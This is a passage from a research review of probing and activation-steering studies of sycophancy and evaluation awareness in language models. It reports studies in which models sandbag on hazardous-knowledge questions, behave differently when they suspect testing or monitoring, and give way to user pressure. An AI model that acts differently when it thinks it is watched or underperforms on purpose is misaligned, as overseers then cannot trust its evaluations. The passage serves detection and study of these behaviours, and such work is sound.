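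The same problem affects some training data for monitors. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) labels agreement with a false claim as sycophantic and agreement with a true claim as not sycophantic. It uses only facts the model judges correctly. A probe could learn these labels by detecting false statements rather than sycophancy.

The result for praise doesn't have this problem, because the researchers varied praise independently of correctness. If agreement and praise both depended strongly on a common feature for pleasing the user, their directions should have a clearly positive similarity. But the researchers, not the model, added the praise to the replies, so the activations show how a model represents flattering text, which may differ from what leads it to flatter someone.

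### Steering one behaviour at a time

Vennemeyer and colleagues also steered three models along each direction. The table shows the average change in the intended behaviour across layers, in percentage points, with the largest change in any other behaviour in brackets.

| Model | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 16.6 (1.0) | 8.7 (0.4) | 9.3 (0.4) |
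| Qwen3-4B | 10.4 (1.5) | 4.1 (0.2) | 3.9 (0.0) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.1 (0.6) | 7.6 (2.2) | 38.8 (7.9) |

These figures are weaker evidence than they seem that sycophantic and genuine agreement are separate. Before steering, the models agreed with essentially all true claims and almost no false ones, so adding the direction for sycophantic agreement could not raise genuine agreement, and subtracting the direction for genuine agreement could not lower sycophantic agreement. A single direction for agreement of any kind could have produced the same results, because adding it would make a model accept false claims and subtracting it would make the model reject true ones.

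A test on harder questions avoids part of this problem. In that test, Qwen3-30B agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its responses and with true claims in 6.2%. Adding the direction for genuine agreement raised agreement with true claims to 9.1%, but agreement with misinformation only to 50.7%. Subtracting the direction for sycophantic agreement lowered agreement with misinformation to 45.3% and agreement with true claims to 6.0%. These effects are small, but a single agreement direction would not easily explain why the two directions mainly affected different types of claim.

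This also helps explain why earlier researchers could steer "sycophancy" with one direction. A difference-in-means direction computed from examples of several sycophantic behaviours overlaps with the direction for each behaviour, so adding it can change several behaviours at once.

### Agreeing with both sides

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested whether a direction meant to reduce sycophancy also reduces agreement with true statements. Buchan gave Llama 3 8B both sides of each topic in separate prompts, such as "Cats are better than dogs" and "Dogs are better than cats", and classified a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time, regardless of which side was correct.

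The steering direction was the average activation before the model disagreed minus the average before it agreed. Without steering, the model agreed with about 93% of statements on sycophantic topics and 96% of well-established facts, such as that the Earth is round. When Buchan varied the steering strength, agreement at a strength of 2.0 was 9% on sycophantic topics and 72% on facts. (In the main test at the same strength, factual agreement fell by an average of only 14%.)

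Buchan concludes that the steering direction represents disagreement in general, but that some kinds of agreement are easier to disrupt. Activations for sycophantic and factual agreement varied along largely different directions, yet the steering direction overlapped about equally with both sets. The different directions of variation may only reflect subject matter, since the sycophantic topics were mostly preferences, such as those about pets and drinks.

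Since the starting rates were similar, factual agreement does not seem to have had further to fall. But rates near 100% are a poor measure of how firmly a model agrees. If the log-odds of agreeing are 3 for one statement and 8 for another, the model agrees with the first 95% of the time and the second 99.97% of the time. Lowering both log-odds by 5 reduces these rates to 12% and 95%. So a single agreement direction could affect the two kinds of statement very differently without distinguishing between them. Comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" before and after steering would test this.

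How well steering preserved agreement with facts also depended on the prompt. The main prompt asked the model to answer as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt, the model agreed with only 5% of the sycophantic statements even without steering. Steering at half the strength lowered its agreement with facts from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. On Mistral 7B, steering barely worked, reducing sycophantic agreement from 96% to 85%.

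### Facts, opinions and "Are you sure?"

Some models may also use different directions for giving way on a fact and giving way on an opinion. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, wrote conversations in which the assistant corrected a false claim or stayed neutral on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. They compared replies that gave way with replies that did not. The directions for facts and opinions had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B but −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B.

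Accordingly, probes transferred better between facts and opinions in Gemma than in Llama. A probe trained on facts had an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions in Gemma and 0.61 in Llama, and one trained on opinions reached 0.87 on facts in Gemma and 0.70 in Llama. A probe trained on both reached 0.92 on each in Llama. One direction in Llama can therefore detect both behaviours that well, even though their separate directions are nearly perpendicular.

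Chen and colleagues found stronger evidence of separate mechanisms by looking at attention heads. They chose multiple-choice questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly on its own but got wrong when the user suggested a wrong answer. They copied the output of one head at a time from the run without the suggestion into the run with it, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. Certain heads in early layers had a large effect. Ablating a few of these heads greatly reduced sycophantic agreement while largely preserving accuracy on questions without a suggestion.

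Of the 10 most influential early heads, 8 stayed the same when the question had no answer options, when the user gave the opinion in a second message, or when the user described the wrong answer without naming it. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", the overlap fell to 4 of 10, and the correlation between the heads' effects fell to 0.27, from at least 0.73 in the other cases. Several of the heads specific to this kind of doubt encoded the model's original correct answer, which suggests that they help suppress it.

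These results show that a stated opinion and a bare expression of doubt influence the model through partly different components. They don't establish how many dimensions sycophancy occupies, because different heads can write to the same direction in the residual stream.

### Three apparent motives

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by the motive for agreeing. They gave Gemma 2 9B personas that agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, plus a neutral persona. They had each persona respond to the same 948 situations involving social pressure, then subtracted the neutral persona's activation to remove what the situations had in common.

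Linear probes told the three modes apart perfectly from layer 14 onwards, while a language model that saw only the responses picked the correct persona out of five 57.8% of the time. But the persona descriptions contain different words, so the activations were likely to be separable whether or not the model has distinct modes of sycophancy. The researchers therefore wrote situations that should induce each mode without a persona. Probes trained on these reached 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. Probes trained on one kind of prompt and tested on the other reached only 81.7%, even after the researchers corrected for a constant difference between the two kinds of prompt.

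The modes overlapped considerably. Their average shifts from the neutral persona had cosine similarities of 0.63 to 0.87, and directions common to all three accounted for about 40% of the variance in these shifts. Adding eight directions for the approval-seeking mode to a neutral run recovered 98% of the intended change in the model's output. Removing even 32 directions for a mode from a run with the matching persona had less than 7% of the effect of removing the whole layer's output. The removal affected only one layer and the last token, so later layers could have recovered the information from earlier tokens. This test was much weaker than ablation at every layer and token, which Arditi and colleagues had used for refusal.

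The circuits were less distinct than the representations. Of the 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered considerably more for the warm mode than for the other two, and none was specific to approval-seeking or conflict avoidance. The 26 may not form a dedicated circuit. At layer 22, all six heads with detailed results affected the warm mode most, so the warm mode's output may simply be more sensitive to any change. Jain and colleagues have not yet tested whether steering can turn one mode into another.

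### A direction that failed on new questions

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction that predicts whether a model will give in to pushback. They asked Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B trivia questions, then challenged the answers with doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or the opinion of others. The models replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases.

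The researchers recorded the activation just before the second answer. In a pilot with 26 cases of giving way and 26 of holding firm, a difference-in-means direction for Qwen separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81. But they calculated this score on the same cases they used to find the direction.

Such a score can be high even with meaningless labels. If a class contains n activations, its average includes 1/n of each of them. The score of an activation x along the difference in means therefore includes

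(x·x)/n,

which pushes it towards its own class. With few examples and many dimensions, this can separate the classes by itself. When Aamir and Bin Adil tested the pilot direction on questions they had not used to find it, the AUROC fell to 0.53.

For the main experiment, they used several checks:

- They compared cases of giving way and holding firm within the same question, then averaged the differences. This keeps the direction from learning which topics the model is unsure about.
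- They held out whole questions for testing. Cases from the same question share most of their text, so leaving out only one case would let the direction benefit from the others.
- They shuffled the labels within each question 20 times and repeated the analysis, to find out what scores the method gives when there is nothing to find.
- They used the same method to find a direction for whether the prompt contained any pushback, which the activations were bound to reflect.
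- They decided in advance that a usable direction needed an AUROC of at least 0.70 and a score more than two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

| AUROC | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Two standard deviations above shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Pushback present or absent | 1.000 | 1.000 |

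Neither model came close to 0.70 on held-out questions. Qwen's score of 0.582 slightly exceeded the threshold from shuffled labels, but it was the best result from 28 layers, so chance could explain the difference. The control shows that the method can find a strong signal. It is weaker evidence that the method can find a faint one, because a prompt with pushback contains an extra message, which makes it easy to detect.

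### What the failed direction leaves open

The null result may not apply to larger models, which Aamir and Bin Adil suggest testing next. It concerns what the model represents before its second answer, whereas Vennemeyer et al. and Baez et al. read activations after the reply, when the model had already processed the words in which it agreed or held firm. Their high AUROCs therefore don't conflict with the null result.

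Aamir and Bin Adil did not test whether their directions change behaviour, because they assume a direction must predict a behaviour before it can steer it. But Luikham's deception directions controlled behaviour without predicting it well, and a direction for giving way might do the same.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) reports that sycophancy could be detected accurately in the residual stream, but that steering there worked poorly. In Gemma 3 4B, a probe on the residual stream distinguished giving way from holding firm with 99.6% accuracy. Steering along the probe's direction raised the accuracy of the model's second answers only from 42.6% to 46.9%, while steering selected attention heads raised it to 53.6%. In Llama 3.2 3B, steering along the residual-stream direction raised accuracy from 37.2% to 39.0%, and steering the heads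 raised it to 49.3%.

The success of head steering in Llama implies that adding vectors to the residual stream, one for each steered layer, can also control whether the model gives way, although the residual-stream probe did not find these vectors. Each layer adds its heads' outputs to the residual stream through a fixed linear map, so adding a constant vector to several heads in one layer is equivalent to adding one constant vector to the residual stream.

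### Whether one behaviour needs several dimensions

The difference between flattering users and contradicting them may also add dimensions. Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, had responses rewritten in steps to be more sycophantic or more opposed to the user. They selected sparse autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B that became steadily more active as the responses moved in one direction or the other. The first two principal components of these features tracked the intensity of sycophancy and of rejection.

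This suggests that rejection is not just a low level of sycophancy. But the researchers had selected one group of features for rejection and another for sycophancy, which made two components likely. They could also place rejecting, neutral and sycophantic responses on a single scale using only the sycophantic features.

More than one direction can also reduce sycophancy. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) steered models with directions for roles such as a sceptic or a judge, which other researchers had extracted without targeting sycophancy. According to Aamir and Bin Adil's summary, these directions achieved 68–98% of the reduction from a direction made for the purpose, although the two kinds were largely independent. As with refusal cones, different effective directions can act on the same later mechanism.

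Baez and colleagues came closest to testing whether one dimension or two works better for controlling sycophancy. They steered Llama either with a single vector derived from factual and opinion examples combined, or with two vectors whose strengths they could adjust independently. The lowest sycophancy rates with the single vector were 11% on facts and 14% on opinions, compared with 9% and 7% with two vectors.

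The improvement on opinions is substantial, but adjusting two strengths allows many more combinations, so the lowest rate will tend to be lower by chance. The researchers also report the lowest rate for each behaviour separately, so the results for facts and opinions may come from different settings. To show that two dimensions are better, they would have to choose one pair of strengths using some conversations, then find that it beats the best single vector for both behaviours in new conversations.

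## Situational awareness and knowing when it is a test

Situational awareness covers several things a model may represent: that it is a language model, that it is in training or already in public use, and that someone is testing it. One doesn't imply the others, since a model can represent that it is an AI assistant and still treat a test as a real conversation. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), one of the seven components of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a common benchmark, covers telling tests from real use.

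Researchers looking for directions have concentrated on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell when it is being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 separately measures grader awareness, a model's recognition that something will score its output. Grader awareness increased during training and was lower in deployment settings. Neither line of research shows whether a model's knowledge that it is a model has its own direction.

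*EvalDetectBench* also distinguishes a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to consider whether it is being tested and act on the answer. A probe shows only that the activations contain information that could distinguish a test from real use, which doesn't establish either the ability or the tendency.

### A direction from paired prompts

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) computed a direction in the activations of Llama 3.3 70B from questions about the model's own situation. One prompt asks whether the model knows it is being evaluated and offers the answers (A) yes and (B) no. The researchers added "A" to one copy of the prompt and "B" to another, and recorded the activation at that letter. They then took the difference between the average activations for "tested" answers and "deployed" answers. Everything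 before the letter is the same within a pair, and the researchers balanced the two letters, so topic, length and letter cancel out. Other differences between the answers remain, so if "tested" usually goes with "yes", for example, the direction will partly represent agreement.

To classify a new prompt, they averaged the component along this direction over all its tokens. They tried six sets of training prompts at each of the model's 80 layers and, for each set, kept the layer that performed best on SAD. The probe trained on yes/no questions had an AUROC of 0.816 at layer 23, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for prompt length. It classified as tests 100% of the prompts in an insider-trading test and 94% in a sandbagging test, but only 37% in a set of short lying scenarios that resemble real situations. It also flagged as tests some real users' requests that looked like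 benchmark maths problems.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether steering could undo sandbagging. Llama answered 58.6% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge correctly, but only 15.6% when the prompt led it to underperform. They measured how much of this loss each intervention reversed:

recovery = (steered accuracy − 15.6%) / (58.6% − 15.6%).

Steering with the probes recovered less than 5%, or about two percentage points. The best sparse autoencoder feature recovered 25%, and adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. But a feature for Japanese emoticons recovered up to 22%, so some features may have worked only by disrupting the model. The probes may have failed because the model was following a prompt and did not have to infer anything from the style of the questions. Nguyen and colleagues likewise suspect that, for this task, the model did not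 use its representation of being tested.

Hua, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently during evaluations and found a direction whose removal suppressed this behaviour, as Devbunova (2026) reports in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* Such a direction can therefore control behaviour, at least when training has linked the two.

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) steered models that hadn't had this special training. Steering at a single layer changed the models' AUROC for detecting tests by at most 0.017. Steering at three layers of Llama 3.1 8B lowered it by up to 0.123, while random vectors had no such effect. A push along one direction may be too weak at a single layer, so this result doesn't mean that the concept has three dimensions. Nayan and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abdelnabi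 and Salem, in which steering the reasoning model QwQ-32B raised the share of responses that mentioned a test from 17.8% to 58.0%, or lowered it to 0.8%.

Using the same three-layer steering to push Llama towards "evaluation" raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it towards "deployment" lowered the rate by as much. But when Nayan and colleagues told 35 models in plain words that a grader would assess the response, average compliance fell by 4.8 points. If the direction represented only "this is a test", we would expect adding it to have an effect closer to that of telling the model so. The direction may also represent exam format, which could encourage a model to answer whatever it is asked.

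### What six models represent and what they write

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, applied Hua and colleagues' method to six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used the same 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one tells the model it is talking to a real user and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The direction at each layer is the average difference in activations between the two prompts at the last token. They tested it on 100 prompts from the honesty benchmark MASK and 100 requests from real users. At the best layer, the direction had an AUROC above 0.7 in every model, while random directions stayed near 0.5.

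Nemotron 49B differed from the other five models. Its AUROC was about 0.8 in the earliest layers, then fell to around chance. Averaging over all tokens revealed a signal in the middle layers, but the AUROC was about 0.3, so the probe tended to rank tests and real requests the wrong way round. Heidari and colleagues found that the sign of this signal depended on the benchmark. A direction that represented only "this is a test" should not reverse between benchmarks, so the pairs must have captured something else as well, at least in this model.

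The researchers also checked whether the models mentioned being tested. They generated three responses to each of 1,000 MASK prompts, and another language model judged each response on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changed its answer because it was aware of the test). At least 93.9% of each model's responses scored 0. The rank correlation between the probe's score and the judge's score was below 0.19 in magnitude at every layer of every model.

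This sounds like almost no relationship, but the correlation could not have been high when so few responses showed awareness. If a share p of responses show it, and we treat all positive scores as equal, the rank correlation ρ depends on the probe's AUROC for finding those responses:

ρ = √(12p(1 − p)) × (AUROC − 0.5).

With p = 0.05, a perfect probe would reach a correlation of only 0.38. The highest correlation, 0.188 in Qwen3 32B, corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.74, or 0.26 if the correlation was negative. The comparison with random directions is better evidence of a weak relationship. The best random direction reached 0.134 in that model, and random directions had higher correlations than the probe in four of the six models. However, every prompt in this comparison came from MASK, so the difference between tests and real requests could not raise the probe's correlation.

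The results also depend on the judge's instructions. On a looser 0–100 scale, the judge gave positive scores to 57–67% of responses from fine-tuned Olmo 3 models, compared with 3–6% on the original scale. Most of the extra cases the researchers examined contained reasoning about an assigned role but did not mention a test.

Steering towards "evaluation" raised the average judge score by up to 0.2 points in Olmo 3 32B, 0.7 in Olmo 3 7B and 1.5 in Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 32B, the effect was irregular and some settings produced empty responses. Scores were already close to zero, so steering towards "deployment" could hardly lower them. As with Luikham's deception directions, a direction that predicts individual responses poorly can still change them. At full strength, the added vector was as long as an average activation, which is a large change. Heidari and colleagues measured whether the models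 talked about tests, not whether they behaved more safely.

The distinction was already present in Olmo 3 before fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning, its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the original in the 7B model and 0.83 in the 32B model, and later training barely changed the direction.

### Exam format and the choice of wording

Benchmark questions often look like exams, while real requests usually don't. Devbunova separated format from purpose by rewriting real requests as exam questions and taking opening lines of dialogue from a conversational benchmark. The table shows how often, as a percentage, probes at layer 24 of Llama 3.1 8B classified the prompts in each group as tests.

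| Probe trained on | Exam questions | Benchmark dialogue | Real requests | Real requests in exam format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions and real requests | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe had clearly learned exam format, and a formal tone without that format had almost no effect. The second probe shows that one direction is enough to classify all four groups, but not that this direction represents being tested. An opening line of dialogue may contain no sign of a test, so a probe that recognises every such line has probably learned the benchmark's style. A language model had also rewritten the real requests, so the probe could have identified them by that model's style. *EvalDetectBench* corrects for a similar confound, which is the identity of the model that generated a text.

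Neither probe classified any prompts from two standard sets of harmful requests as tests, but Nguyen and colleagues' yes/no probe flagged most prompts in three of the four deception tests. The datasets and models differ, but we would expect this if the first method detects exam format and the second detects something closer to artificial scenarios.

*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much a direction depends on wording. Noël combined six ways of announcing a test with six ways of announcing ordinary use, always around the same tasks, which gave 36 directions per model. Across ten models, directions from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with an average of 0.37 for directions from different wording. Noël attributes 27% of the variance in the directions to a component they all share, 40% to the test wording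 and 32% to the deployment wording.

If these components are additive, two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.67 when they share the test wording, 0.59 when they share the deployment wording and 0.27 when they share neither. Each direction shares the test wording with five others, the deployment wording with five and neither with 25, so the average is 0.37, as Noël measured. A researcher who writes both wordings from scratch should therefore expect a cosine similarity closer to 0.27 with an earlier direction.

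Nobody has directly measured how many dimensions evaluation awareness occupies. Noël's result comes closest, but it describes how directions vary with wording, and is compatible with a single test direction mixed with components specific to each wording. In that case, averaging over many wordings would recover the test direction. The component the wordings share could also represent something broader, such as any statement about who the model is talking to.

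Good performance on SAD is weak evidence for any of these possibilities. Noël found that a classifier using only word counts could separate SAD's test items from its deployment items with an AUROC of 0.993. When Nayan and colleagues rewrote SAD prompts, Gemma 2 9B's own classifications fell from 57.5% correct to 33.8%, while a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They present this as evidence of a representation independent of format, but the probe may have relied on words that survived the rewriting.

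Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness and related behaviour across up to 37 models. They found that only one of the 15 correlations between the measures was significant, and concluded that evaluation awareness is not one trait. This conclusion is about differences between models, so a single direction within each model could still represent whether it is being tested.

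Unreliable measurement could also hide a common trait. In four Qwen 2.5 models, Noël estimated the reliability of a score based on one wording at 0.018, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A measure with reliability R should correlate with anything else at no more than √R, which is 0.13 here. If the probe scores in the larger comparison were similarly unreliable, we would expect their correlations to be near zero even if all the scores reflected one trait.

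### Whether larger models use different cues

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain why. Another language model sorted the explanations. In models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the explanations concerned formatting or artificial details such as mock names. In the two largest models, Gemma 3 12B and Phi-3 Medium, this share fell to about 60%, while about 35% of explanations involved recognising a known benchmark or reasoning about the prompt's purpose.

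They also estimated how much each token contributed to a model's preference for answering "Evaluation" over "Deployment". The most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total in Phi-3 Mini and 45% in Phi-3 Medium.

These results suggest that larger models draw on more than format, but they don't show that the test direction itself changes meaning. A model's explanation may not match its computation, and influence spread over more tokens could come from a wider range of surface cues. Recognising a benchmark from memory also differs from understanding the context. Steering provides some evidence about the direction. It changed the answer from "evaluation" to "deployment" on about 40% of 200 prompts in the two largest models and 16–26% in the other four.

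*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compares how well probes for evaluation awareness work at different layers. In Qwen 2.5, the best layer was almost at the end of the 1.5B and 3B models, but only 2–3% of the way through the 14B and 32B models. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the distinction between tests and ordinary use more abstractly and make it available at earlier layers.

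The early peak could mean the opposite. In the 14B model, it falls at the first of 48 layers, and Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step. Before the first attention step, an activation contains little beyond the identity of its token, so an average over the prompt mostly reflects which words the prompt contains. Noël also disputes the shift itself, because testing on a different sample of SAD items moved the best layer by 26% of the network's depth in the median model and by 83% in the most extreme case.

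### Anthropic's measurements

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with a probe and with an activation verbalizer, a tool that describes activations in words. In simulated test conversations that did not openly mention evaluation, 7.6% of the model's turns showed awareness, usually only in the activations, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. In about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own coding sessions, only seven showed awareness.

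Anthropic built the probe from descriptions of the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. The probe was noisy, and its results correlated only weakly with the verbalizer's. Either method could be missing awareness that the other detects, or responding to something other than awareness.

Anthropic steered the model with three vectors from an earlier version of it. They came from contrasts between agents that do and do not recognise a test, outputs that are and are not under review, and agents that do and do not behave differently when observed. Inhibiting them modestly increased cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts, but had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, adds that inhibiting the vector for monitoring led to the most misaligned behaviour, though still less than in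 two earlier Claude models without steering.

Monitoring differs from testing because a company can also monitor real use. If the monitoring vector matters most, the model may behave better because it expects someone to see the output, whether or not it thinks the situation is a test. The three vectors don't show that there are three dimensions, because Anthropic chose the contrasts and the resulting directions may overlap.

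Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* already included experiments of this kind. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessors did, but that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Steering Claude Mythos 5 against grader awareness changed how it communicated in coding tasks.

### Exam format, artificial content and suspicion

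A model's representation of "this is a test" could combine at least three things: the format of an exam, artificial content and the model's suspicion that it is being tested. Suppose activations encode these on three separate axes. Typical tests average (1, 1, 1) and real requests (0, 0, 0), so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 1, 1)/√3. An exam question pasted in by a student, at (1, 0, 0), scores 0.58 along this direction, and so does a realistic scenario that makes the model suspicious, at (0, 0, 1). The direction separates typical tests from typical requests, but someone who sees only the score can't tell which of the three is present.

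There is a hint of such a mixture in Gemma 3 1B. Nayan and colleagues found no sparse autoencoder feature whose cosine similarity to the probe's direction exceeded 0.20 in magnitude, and most of the features that differed strongly between tests and real use concerned formatting. Nayan and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, and a 1-billion-parameter model may have little suspicion of being tested.

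To separate exam format, artificial content and whether a prompt is actually a test, researchers need prompts that vary one of these at a time. They could write exam questions with realistic content, ordinary requests with obvious placeholder names, and tests that look like everyday messages. They would then train a probe on some combinations and test it on others, using text from new sources and several wordings. If a probe for artificial content still works when the format changes, it is detecting more than format.

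Suspicion can come from a task's environment as well as from the task itself. To help separate the two, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) uses coding sessions from the UK AI Security Institute's own work as real deployment data. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because people probably don't yet give models certain high-stakes tasks in real life. Another check is to rewrite tests to look more realistic. *Claude Knows When You're Testing It*, a secondhand account of Anthropic's research by jeibros, reports that such edits weakened the internal signal. This shows that the signal responds to artificial content, but that response may or may not come with suspicion.

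Suspicion is the hardest of the three to label because, as with deception, the label depends on what the model believes. One option is to keep the final request identical and vary earlier information about whether the conversation is real, without using words such as "test" or "evaluation". A direction that changes with this information across many scenarios would be a better candidate for suspicion than one based on exam questions.

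Researchers could then use the same ablation test as for fabrication and omission to check whether the model's response to tests depends on more than one direction. If format and suspicion each still affect its behaviour after they ablate the other's direction, and ablating a single direction never removes both effects, controlling that response takes at least two dimensions.

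## What the number of dimensions means for steering

If one direction controls a behaviour, a developer who wants to change it has one steering strength to choose, and testing five strengths takes five experiments. Testing every combination of the same five strengths takes 25 experiments with two directions and 3,125 with five. As the number of combinations tested grows, the best result is more likely to be due to chance.

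Adding k perpendicular unit vectors moves an activation a distance of √k. If the model's text becomes incoherent beyond a certain distance, four directions added together can each be only half as strong as one added alone. Ablation erases everything the model stores along the removed directions, including information unrelated to the behaviour. For example, ablating three or five safety directions began to make Qwen's answers incoherent.

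Using too few directions, on the other hand, can leave part of a behaviour in place. A developer might ablate the refusal direction, see the model answer harmful requests, and not notice that it still refuses when the prompt tells it to. This mistake is more likely when suppressing a behaviour than when causing it, because one direction that triggers the behaviour is enough to cause it.

### When two behaviours share part of a direction

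Steering one behaviour may also change another. Suppose warmth has the direction a = (1, 0) and sycophancy the direction b = (0.5, 0.866), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. Adding one unit of a to make a model warmer also moves its activations 0.5 units along b. To avoid this, one can remove a's component along b and add a − 0.5b = (0.75, −0.433) instead.

| Vector added | Length | Movement along a | Movement along b |
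|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| a − 0.5b | 0.866 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4/3 × (a − 0.5b) | 1.155 | 1 | 0 |

The corrected vector no longer moves activations along b, but it has a length of only 0.866 and loses a quarter of its intended effect. Restoring that effect takes a longer vector. If the cosine similarity is c, the shortest vector that moves activations one unit along a and none along b has length

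1/√(1 − c²).

This is 1.155 for a cosine of 0.5 but 2.29 for a cosine of 0.9, so separating two very similar behaviours takes much stronger steering.

*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that steering became much less effective when the directions for five personality traits were made fully perpendicular. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) found that this kind of correction reduced interference between traits but did not eliminate it. Warmth and sycophancy were hard to separate, and hardly any of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic. The overlap may therefore come partly from the examples, in which case subtracting it could remove some of the warmth.

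*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) extended the correction to four values that an answer about climate change might emphasise: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and duties to future generations. If G is the matrix of cosine similarities between the directions, and w lists the desired movement along each one, the corrected strengths are G⁻¹w. In the two-direction example, w = (1, 0) gives 4/3 of a and −2/3 of b, as in the last row of the table.

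They steered Llama 3.2 3B towards one value at a time and asked a language model whether the steered or the unsteered answer emphasized each value more. If steering had no effect, the steered answer would be picked 50% of the time. The net steering effect is how often the steered answer was picked for the intended value, minus how often it was picked on average for the other three. The difference-in-means directions had cosine similarities of 0.54 to 0.87, and the correction raised the net effect from 5.9% to 14.0%.

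Most of that gain came from the other values, whose average share fell from 49.4% to 42.9%, while the intended value's share rose only from 55.2% to 56.8%. Before the correction, steering had barely changed the other values on average. Afterwards, the model emphasised them less than it did without steering. This raises the net effect, but it is a new side effect for a developer who wanted to leave those values alone. Simply instructing the model to emphasise a value gave a net effect of 16.9%, which was not significantly different from that of the corrected steering.

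### Why cosine similarity is a poor guide to side effects

The worked example describes movement in activation space, but behaviour may not change to match. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering each of about 50 behaviours affected 67 behaviours in two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B. They steered each behaviour at five strengths on up to 96 prompts, and another language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

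Between 33% and 50% of the pairs showed a significant side effect. The median effect was 0.20–0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Cosine similarity between the two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several variants explained 23%. A direction's similarity to the refusal direction did not help predict whether it would increase refusals.

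Steering towards behaviour A often affects behaviour B differently from how steering towards B affects A. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18–26% had effects with opposite signs. Cosine similarity is the same whichever behaviour comes first, so it can't predict these differences.

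Ong and colleagues did better by treating the two behaviours differently. They used ordinary, unsteered text to fit a linear map W from the steered layer to one four to five layers later, and a probe r for the other behaviour at that later layer. Their forecast for a steering vector v is

r·(Wv).

For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68–78% of cases. Always guessing the more common outcome was right in 50–58%.

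Steering with one vector can affect another vector's behaviour even when their cosine similarity is small. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), the vectors for five traits of an AI agent, such as autonomy and persistence, had cosine similarities of at most 0.086 but still affected one another's behaviours. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the same pair of tone vectors could be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. Side effects can be modest, though. When *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model to be more nervous, the effect on carelessness, a correlated trait, was 18% as large as the effect on nervousness.

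### Many vectors can have the same effect

A steering vector that works may seem to reveal how the model represents a behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that it does not, because many other vectors would have worked equally well. For a small push, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

αJv,

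where α is the strength, v the steering vector, and J a matrix that describes how sensitive each output score is to each entry of the activation. If J gives zero for some vector u, then v + u has the same effect as v:

J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv.

If later layers use only the first entry of a two-entry activation, the vectors (1, 2) and (1, −2) steer the model identically, even though their cosine similarity is −0.6. Both vectors would pass a test of whether steering works, but the direction the model uses is (1, 0).

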